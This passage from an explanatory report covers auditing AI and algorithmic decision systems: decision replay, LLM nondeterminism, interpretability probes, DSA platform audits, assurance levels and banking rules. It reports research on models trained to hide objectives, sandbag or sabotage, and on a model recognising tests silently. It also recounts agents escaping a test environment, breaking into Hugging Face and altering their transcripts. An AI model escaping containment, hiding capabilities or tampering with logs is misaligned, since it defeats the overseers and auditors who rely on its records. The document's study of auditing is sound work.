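If the score and the action both match, the auditor has good evidence that this software and these inputs produced the decision. If the score differs, an input may be missing, the version may be wrong, or somebody may have changed the log. Tiny differences usually come from rounding and matter only for payments very close to the threshold. If the score matches but the action doesn't, something other than the score affected the action. For example, if the blocking threshold is 75 and the system blocked a payment that scored 71, the auditor should look for a separate rule or a manual block.

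A mismatch between the replayed and actual results can be the most useful finding. At Knight Capital, replaying the morning's orders through the new code would have produced ordinary trades. The difference from the actual trades would have suggested that one of the servers was running different code.

Auditors can also replay a random sample to check the log as a whole. If all 300 decisions in a sample match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of logged decisions would fail to match. Auditors can also change one input and run the case again, which is a paired test without real payments or interference from other customers. If changing only the postcode moves the score from 71 to 78, the postcode determined whether the payment was passed or blocked.

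A replay doesn't show that the decision was right. If the bank stored the wrong billing address, the replay will reproduce the mistake.

### What code reveals that outputs don't

A log may show that a lender rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, but many causes could produce the same pattern. To narrow them down, an auditor can review the model's inputs, called features, and the code that runs before and after the model.

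A system may rely on a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait it isn't supposed to use. A lender might remove race from its data but keep the postcode, which reveals a lot about race in a segregated city. An auditor can measure how much the remaining inputs reveal by training a simple model to predict race from them. If the predictions are accurate, the lender's software could be using the same information, though that doesn't prove it is. Rerunning applications with only the postcode changed would show how much it affects decisions.

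Another possible cause is a rule applied after the model produces its score. The model might treat two neighbourhoods alike while a later line of code rejects everyone from one of them because of past losses. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this. Testing the whole system from outside would reveal the gap, but the auditor might blame the model, and the lender could then spend months retraining it without solving the problem.

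Code can also contain behaviour that normal tests never trigger. In 2017 Moritz Contag and co-authors found from the code that Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test by comparing the distance the car had covered over time with the profile of the official test.

Code review works less well on the parts of a system that developers train rather than write. The auditor needs to run the model to learn what those parts do with their inputs.

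### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data and published an investigation of it in 2023. The system was automated but not real-time. It ranked about 30,000 people, and city staff then investigated some of those with the highest scores.

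The model used 315 inputs. Ethnicity wasn't one of them, but several inputs described how well a person spoke Dutch, which is a proxy for being an immigrant. The journalists ran the model on different profiles and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

Some inputs came from caseworkers' written comments. The software recorded only whether a caseworker had written something, so praise and criticism could have the same effect. This would have been almost impossible to discover from a list of scores.

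The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. This is the selective-labels problem again, because the model could learn only from the people earlier investigators had chosen. If those investigators had scrutinized some groups more than others, the model could have learned to do the same.

Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned in 2021 that the model risked biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Rotterdam was unusually open, since other agencies refused to hand over their models. But even full access to the model didn't show what happened after the scoring, such as how investigators treated the people on the list or how many of them lost benefits.

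### Why a chatbot's answer is hard to replay

Sampling, retrieval and rounding all make a chatbot's answer hard to replay. Logging the retrieved passages solves the retrieval problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates sampling from rounding because they need different remedies. Rounding is the harder of the two to control. An operator can make sampling repeatable by storing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, or avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token.

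Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does a very large number of such additions for every token.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

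The researchers traced the differences to servers processing several customers' requests together in batches. Batch size changes the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers modified the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. An operator with its own servers could accept that delay, but a bank that rents a model through an API normally can't control the batches.

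Feynman's birthplace is a harmless example, since Queens is part of New York City. The consequences can be larger for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also from 2025, reports that small rounding differences near the start can change the line of reasoning and so affect accuracy. In the study's tests with different numbers of chips, the probability of the most likely token varied roughly five to eleven times as much with a coarser 16-bit format as with a finer one.

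*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A loan chatbot's answer is therefore hardest to reproduce in the cases an auditor would most want to investigate, where "eligible" and "ineligible" are about equally likely.

Even when a replay is inexact, repeated runs help to show whether a wrong answer was a systematic fault or a fluke. With inside access, the auditor can also feed the logged answer back into the model and calculate how likely each token was. If the model gives a logged token almost no probability, the log probably has the wrong model version, instructions or passages. If every token is plausible, the model could have given that answer, but this doesn't prove it did.

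### What weights and training data add

An auditor with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a statement is a lie. Another is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into features that people can often label, for example as "AI regulation".

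The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has abilities it didn't show in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, that tried this. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified one model correctly without further training and two with it. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

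Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden abilities every time. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had hidden anything. The method therefore seems better for measuring what a model can do than for proving concealment.

Training data can help explain where a behaviour came from. An auditor who notices that a chatbot keeps recommending one product can search the data for documents that praise that product. Searching the training data was important in the best-known test of how much inside access helps auditors.

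### The search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked teams of auditors to find it. The objective was to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about these errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to act on them even when this made its answers worse for the user. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

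Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it messages through an API. The first three found the model's problematic objective using a mixture of conversations, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, but the fourth did not find it.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the data. That makes sense, because the training data included documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit.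 A model outside the experiment could acquire an unwanted objective that no document in its training data describes.

AI agents can repeat the search from scratch, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding it. The researchers had developed the agent on the same puzzle, so it might do worse on a new one.

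### Later benchmarks for auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

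| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

None of the tools that read or changed the models' activations did as well as these three. On the models easiest to audit, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the agent slightly worse on average, partly because it followed false leads.

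Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. An outside tool helped the agent find this behaviour by having the model write a user's messages. One of these models invented users from Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated them. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, but it rarely did so with chat alone.

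These results challenge the view that inside access is always better, but they don't show that outside access is enough. The best outside tools let the auditor control the raw format of the text, which many commercial services don't allow. The agent had no tool for searching training data, although such searches were very useful in the earlier experiment. It also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to follow up on good evidence, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the activations. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

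Auditors do better when a model doesn't conceal what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result offers little reassurance about models that hide theirs.

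### Internal activity as audit evidence

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain.

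Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the results suggested that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool outperformed those with other tools, and they could succeed even without the target model's training data. If that holds more widely, the method would help auditors who can't get the data or don't know what to search for.

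But the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so a description could read well and still be partly wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and an auditor should do the same. For example, if a description suggests that a chatbot is favouring one group of customers, a paired test can show whether its answers differ between groups.

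A tool that works well on familiar cases can also work badly on new ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to recognise lies by four language models. They measured how often the probes rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one of those other kinds, extra access to the models' internals made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

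Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

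Anthropic made this change partly because outside methods may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only its written reasoning could miss more of what led to an answer. For now, internal activity is most useful as a source of leads, and auditors should report how they confirmed them.

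### How much inside access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Later experiments suggest that whether it is enough depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of more access, more queries and more computing power for three audit tasks. In one, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing model, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs.

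In another task, the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one sent. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, detection was no better than chance, however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw scores and all the internal layers raised the average detection score from 0.50 to about 0.69, on the same scale as for the lies. The models were small and the data artificial, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial systems. But the reason access helped probably applies to them too, since a developer can invent one false answer more easily than a whole set of internal calculations that fits it.

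For detecting familiar kinds of lies, 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer gave an average score of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without access to any layers. Further layers added almost nothing. A company reluctant to open its whole model could therefore offer part of it, at least for some tasks.

Companies have legitimate reasons to be reluctant to give auditors this access. A model's weights are valuable and easy to copy, and anyone who obtained them could use the model without its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information or trade secrets. Even ordinary API access carries some risk, because outsiders have used it to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

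These are good reasons to control how auditors get access, but rarely to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues hold that the confidence an audit deserves depends partly on how deep its access goes. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, and suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share even in this way, but the auditor would then have to check that system too.

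Controls can also be too strict. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also couldn't query the main model involved. According to the report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either (quoted in Henry's 2026 blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

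The investigators had to rely mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry reports that the agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts, and that METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR couldn't rule out more skillful alterations that it had missed. If OpenAI had preserved a copy of the model that the investigators could run, they could have replayed parts of the incident and compared the results with the transcripts.

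## Documents, interviews and audits required by law

Auditors have to read a company's documents and interview its staff to find out why it released a model after a tester had raised concerns, or whether anyone had the authority to stop the release. This information isn't in the model's weights. Professional audit firms have long audited company accounts this way, and several laws now require companies to hire outside auditors to examine their software.

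### How professional auditors gather evidence

The first audits of large online platforms under EU law followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial statements. As Solarova and colleagues explain, the standard relies on five techniques from financial auditing: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance. An auditor could use all five to check, for example, a bank's rule that a manager must approve every change to its fraud screen's blocking threshold.

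| Technique | What the auditor does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads the list of changes and the approvals | Staff may have filled in approvals afterwards |
| Observation | Watches an employee make a change | People follow rules more carefully when somebody is watching |
| Inquiry | Asks engineers and managers how they make changes | They may describe the policy instead of what they do |
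| Confirmation | Asks the software's supplier for its own list of changes | The supplier's list may be incomplete |
| Re-performance | Repeats the procedure in a copy of the system, including an attempt to skip the approval | The copy may have different settings from the live system |

Interviews are weak evidence on their own, but they can lead an auditor to problems that the official results don't show. For example, an auditor who interviewed OpenAI's expert testers might have learned of their doubts about the version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which didn't appear in the test scores.

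Auditors usually check a sample of records. If they pick 25 threshold changes at random and find an approval for each, up to about 11% of all changes could lack one, at the 95% confidence level. Checking 60 changes with the same result would reduce that to about 5%.

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the company met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Even reasonable assurance applies only to the period and criteria in the report, and the auditor may have missed well-hidden fraud.

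A clean opinion on a control is also weak evidence about results. The bank's managers could approve every change and still choose a threshold that blocks thousands of legitimate payments. The auditor would need the decision log and the outcome labels to discover that. With a chatbot, the auditor can use the five techniques to establish that the bank tested it before launch and that somebody approved the test results, but not that its answers are right.

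Solarova and colleagues also point out that these techniques come from fields where systems change slowly. If an approval step in an accounting system works today, it will probably work tomorrow unless somebody deliberately changes it. An auditor can't assume the same of recommendation software that keeps learning from new data.

### The first audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The auditor's evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules set no thresholds for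 this and leave a lot to their judgement.

Solarova and colleagues compared four of the first reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The comparison covered three rules that depend on how the platforms' algorithms behave.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
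| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that the settings had an influence | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked properly throughout the period |
| No ads based on profiling for users whom the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Reported that YouTube identified minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to those it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was investigating TikTok |
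| No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list of options | Noted that contracts made whoever controlled the data responsible for it | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads that used forbidden keywords |

For the first rule, EY's check on YouTube was the most informative because it looked at what the software did. But EY didn't report how much the settings changed the recommendations, so a setting with a tiny effect could have passed. The Facebook and Instagram reports are almost identical, although the platforms have different users and features.

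None of the checks on sensitive data could rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" might reach much the same audience by selecting people interested in sugar-free recipes and blood-sugar monitors. An auditor can't solve this proxy problem by reading a list of permitted options.

TikTok seems to have received worse audit conclusions because its auditor, KPMG, admitted what it couldn't verify. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions on those points, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If platforms notice this, they will have a reason to prefer auditors who claim more certainty. But the study covered only four reports from two firms, so the pattern might just mean that KPMG was stricter than EY. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may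 describe methods and figures that seem to be missing.

Another study they cite shows why it can be risky to rely on a platform's own account of its software. TikTok lets users see why it recommended a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos. An auditor who only inspected this feature could have confirmed that the explanations existed, but would have needed test accounts to show that many of them were false. This is one reason Solarova and colleagues want DSA auditors to use simulated users.

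### X's change of auditor

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of DSA audits. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. Most platforms received positive opinions, some with comments, on their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The social network X received the most critical audit and was the only platform to receive a negative opinion on these duties.

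X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but didn't produce it. Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI criticised it for not also considering whether leaving the posts up increased risk.

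The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, was already investigating X's handling of these risks. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold their opinion in many such cases, since the Commission might have evidence that the auditors hadn't seen. Auditors issued these disclaimers of opinion for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them, and reports that another scholar doubts whether the Act allows such disclaimers.

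X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

X replaced an auditor that had given negative opinions with one that it could expect to give none. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself. AliExpress did it too, and some other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors so that the two don't become too close. FTI's findings could also turn out to be wrong. But if auditors continue to follow the industry group's advice, a long investigation could leave a platform for years without an audit opinion on the duties the Commission suspects it of neglecting.

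The Act's independence rules bar auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before or after an audit, from accepting fees that depend on the result, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The rules don't prevent a platform from dismissing an auditor after one critical report.

Even a positive audit opinion on systemic risk is reasonable evidence only that a company has a process for managing risks, not that the risks are small. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new feature's risks before launch, which platforms must do if the feature could have a critical impact. They didn't judge whether any particular launch had needed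 an assessment.

The Commission can act without the auditors. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on its own legal findings.

### The 2026 reports and the first chatbot under the Act

Platforms have published a third round of risk assessments and audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has built a library of them that an AI assistant can search, with references to the original pages. This makes it much easier to see whether an auditor has repeated last year's wording or dropped a criticism, as long as readers check the quoted pages themselves.

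ChatGPT isn't in this round of audits, but it will be in a later one. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The first platforms came under these rules in August 2023 and published their audits in the last quarter of 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around the beginning of 2028.

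The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that can in principle search all websites, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that OpenAI will have to submit the search function to independent audits, assess and reduce its risks, and give researchers data. They expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the company. The audits might not cover a conversation in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, such as one in which it flatters a user's bad business idea.

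### Three layers of audit for a generative model

The DSA was written for platforms, and its audits examine a service as people in the EU use it. Mökander and colleagues instead start from the generative model. They propose governance, model and application audits, each of which provides information for the others.

In a governance audit, the auditor reads the developer's policies and interviews its staff to find out who can stop a release, how the company manages risks and what it does after an incident. A model audit tests the model after initial training but before release, when nobody knows all the ways people will use it. The auditor therefore measures general properties, such as how often the model makes false statements and how easily attackers can manipulate it. An application audit examines a product built on the model and should continue as the product and its users change.

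For a bank's loan chatbot, the governance audit might find that the developer tests new versions mainly in English. The model audit could then check other languages and find that the model makes more mistakes in Polish. The bank's auditor, who might otherwise never have tried Polish, would know to test loan questions in that language and could report any failures to the developer.

The proposal depends on these reports reaching the next auditor. A bank can commission an audit of its own chatbot, but it usually has no right to inspect the developer. The developer may consider its audit reports confidential, and the bank may not want to tell an outside company about its chatbot's failures. The three layers also specify only what to examine, not how much confidence a reader should have in the result.

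### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditing the companies that develop the most advanced models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column shows what the paper expected as of January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes | Cost | When feasible |
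|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; API access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
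| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has tampered with the chips before delivery or invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

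Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for the ability to assist cyberattacks and never releases one that fails. At AAL-1, an auditor could run independent tests on one model and read the company's policy. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests, check the records of past releases and ask staff whether anyone had overruled a failed test.

Both auditors could still miss a model that the company never mentioned. At AAL-3, the auditor would track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large, undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, the auditor would also check the computers themselves, in case the company had falsified the records of their use.

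These levels are meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. For example, an auditor might test a model without its filters and then describe the safety of the finished product, or test one product and then describe the safety of the company. An AAL-1 audit can rule out only some of these errors, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields wouldn't call such a brief examination an audit.

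The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't feasible yet because dependable versions of the necessary tools don't exist. For AAL-3, auditors need a complete account of a company's computing power and cryptographic evidence of which models it trained. For AAL-4, they also need logs that reveal any tampering and chips that can prove what software they are running. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a secure environment in which an auditor can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Auditors would also have to be accredited and numerous enough to form independent teams, and AAL-4 would probably require governments to take part.

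For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Higher levels might be worthwhile where a company could gain a lot by cutting corners, or where countries need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by about the middle of 2026. AAL-2 involves months of work and interviews across the company. METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that, which suggests that practice has not caught up, although METR was investigating one incident rather than auditing a whole company.

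Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations could benefit if audits became more common. The levels are still useful to a sceptic because they make it easier to see when a company presents a short test as a thorough audit.

### Independence, interviews and redactions

In most of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor comes to depend financially or structurally on the company it examines. They mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. X's case suggests that rotation helps only if someone other than the company chooses the next auditor.

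Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the company and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. They also want standard contract terms, to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, no auditor could depend on a single client for its revenue, and an oversight body would inspect the audits themselves. These safeguards would help, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Public funding would remove that reason, though governments might struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay people with the same skills.

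Access to staff is also disputed. A company can reasonably refuse to let auditors interrupt every engineer, and some employees know secrets that would be valuable to competitors. But if managers choose who speaks to the auditor, they may leave out people who disagreed with a decision. An auditor could instead pick names from the organisation chart, interview them without managers present and compare their answers with emails and meeting notes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 also receive information from the company's whistleblowing channels, which could reveal problems that employees are afraid to raise in an interview.

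Companies often remove confidential material before they publish a report. They have good reason to, since a detailed account of how testers defeated a safeguard could help others defeat it. But outsiders can't tell whether a deletion protects the public or only the company's reputation. The same doubt applies to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had the right to redact the report.

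Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The public version would be more credible if the auditor marked each deletion, gave the general reason for it and stated whether the remaining text supports the conclusions. If the auditor has no right to publish this information, readers should treat the public version as partly the company's own.

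### Where the law separates the two kinds of system

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of quantitative models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises the new version. The new guidance covers how banks develop, test and monitor models such as statistical fraud screens and credit scores. It excludes generative AI, such as a bank's loan chatbot, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

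Even for the models the guidance does cover, regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but no such request seems to have appeared by early December.

In November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners that partly fills the gap. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework itself, OCC (2026) explains that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is more applicable to generative or agentic ones.

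Under the framework, examiners should give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that follows fixed rules but can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a sensible correction to the April guidance, which excludes software based only on fixed rules from its definition of a model. Some of the most expensive failures, including Knight Capital's, came from such software.

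The OCC's framework covers testing, documentation and internal audit, among other things, but it creates no enforceable requirements for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, so two banks with the same chatbot could face different questions.

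The EU's AI Act is binding, but it too has separate rules for decision systems and generative models. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make sure it keeps logs, and allow for human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the Act doesn't guarantee an outside audit. The creditworthiness category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a system that screens card payments for fraud would normally be exempt from these duties.

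Other rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind most chatbots. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, including by red teaming, and report serious incidents.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but those for high-risk uses have been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Decision systems are generally easier to audit, but their rules will take effect more than two years after those for generative models.

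Illinois will go further than the EU in requiring outside audits of AI developers. A law the state adopted in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of individual hiring tools.

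An annual audit is better suited to the parts of a company that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic examinations for these, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the models' behaviour. An Illinois auditor could reasonably establish once a year who has the power to stop a release, but any finding about how a particular model behaves might be out of date before the report appears.

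There is no federal equivalent. The proposed FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

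## When a generative model makes live decisions

Laws and audit methods mostly treat generative models and decision systems separately, but companies combine them. A language model may read job applications and mark each one "interview" or "reject", or label a post as harassment so that other software removes it. It may advise a bank on credit, or work as an agent that fills in forms and clicks buttons on websites. The model's text can be wrong in all the ways a chatbot's answer can, but another program may act on it before anyone reads it.

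*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A model's statement that a customer will probably repay is a prediction, and "raise the credit limit" is a recommendation. The decision happens when the bank's software accepts the recommendation, and the execution happens when the limit changes. An auditor needs to know at which steps a person could still intervene. Darapaneni and colleagues want operators to record the whole chain from source data to effect, including each handoff between agents.

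### How an error passes from text into a decision

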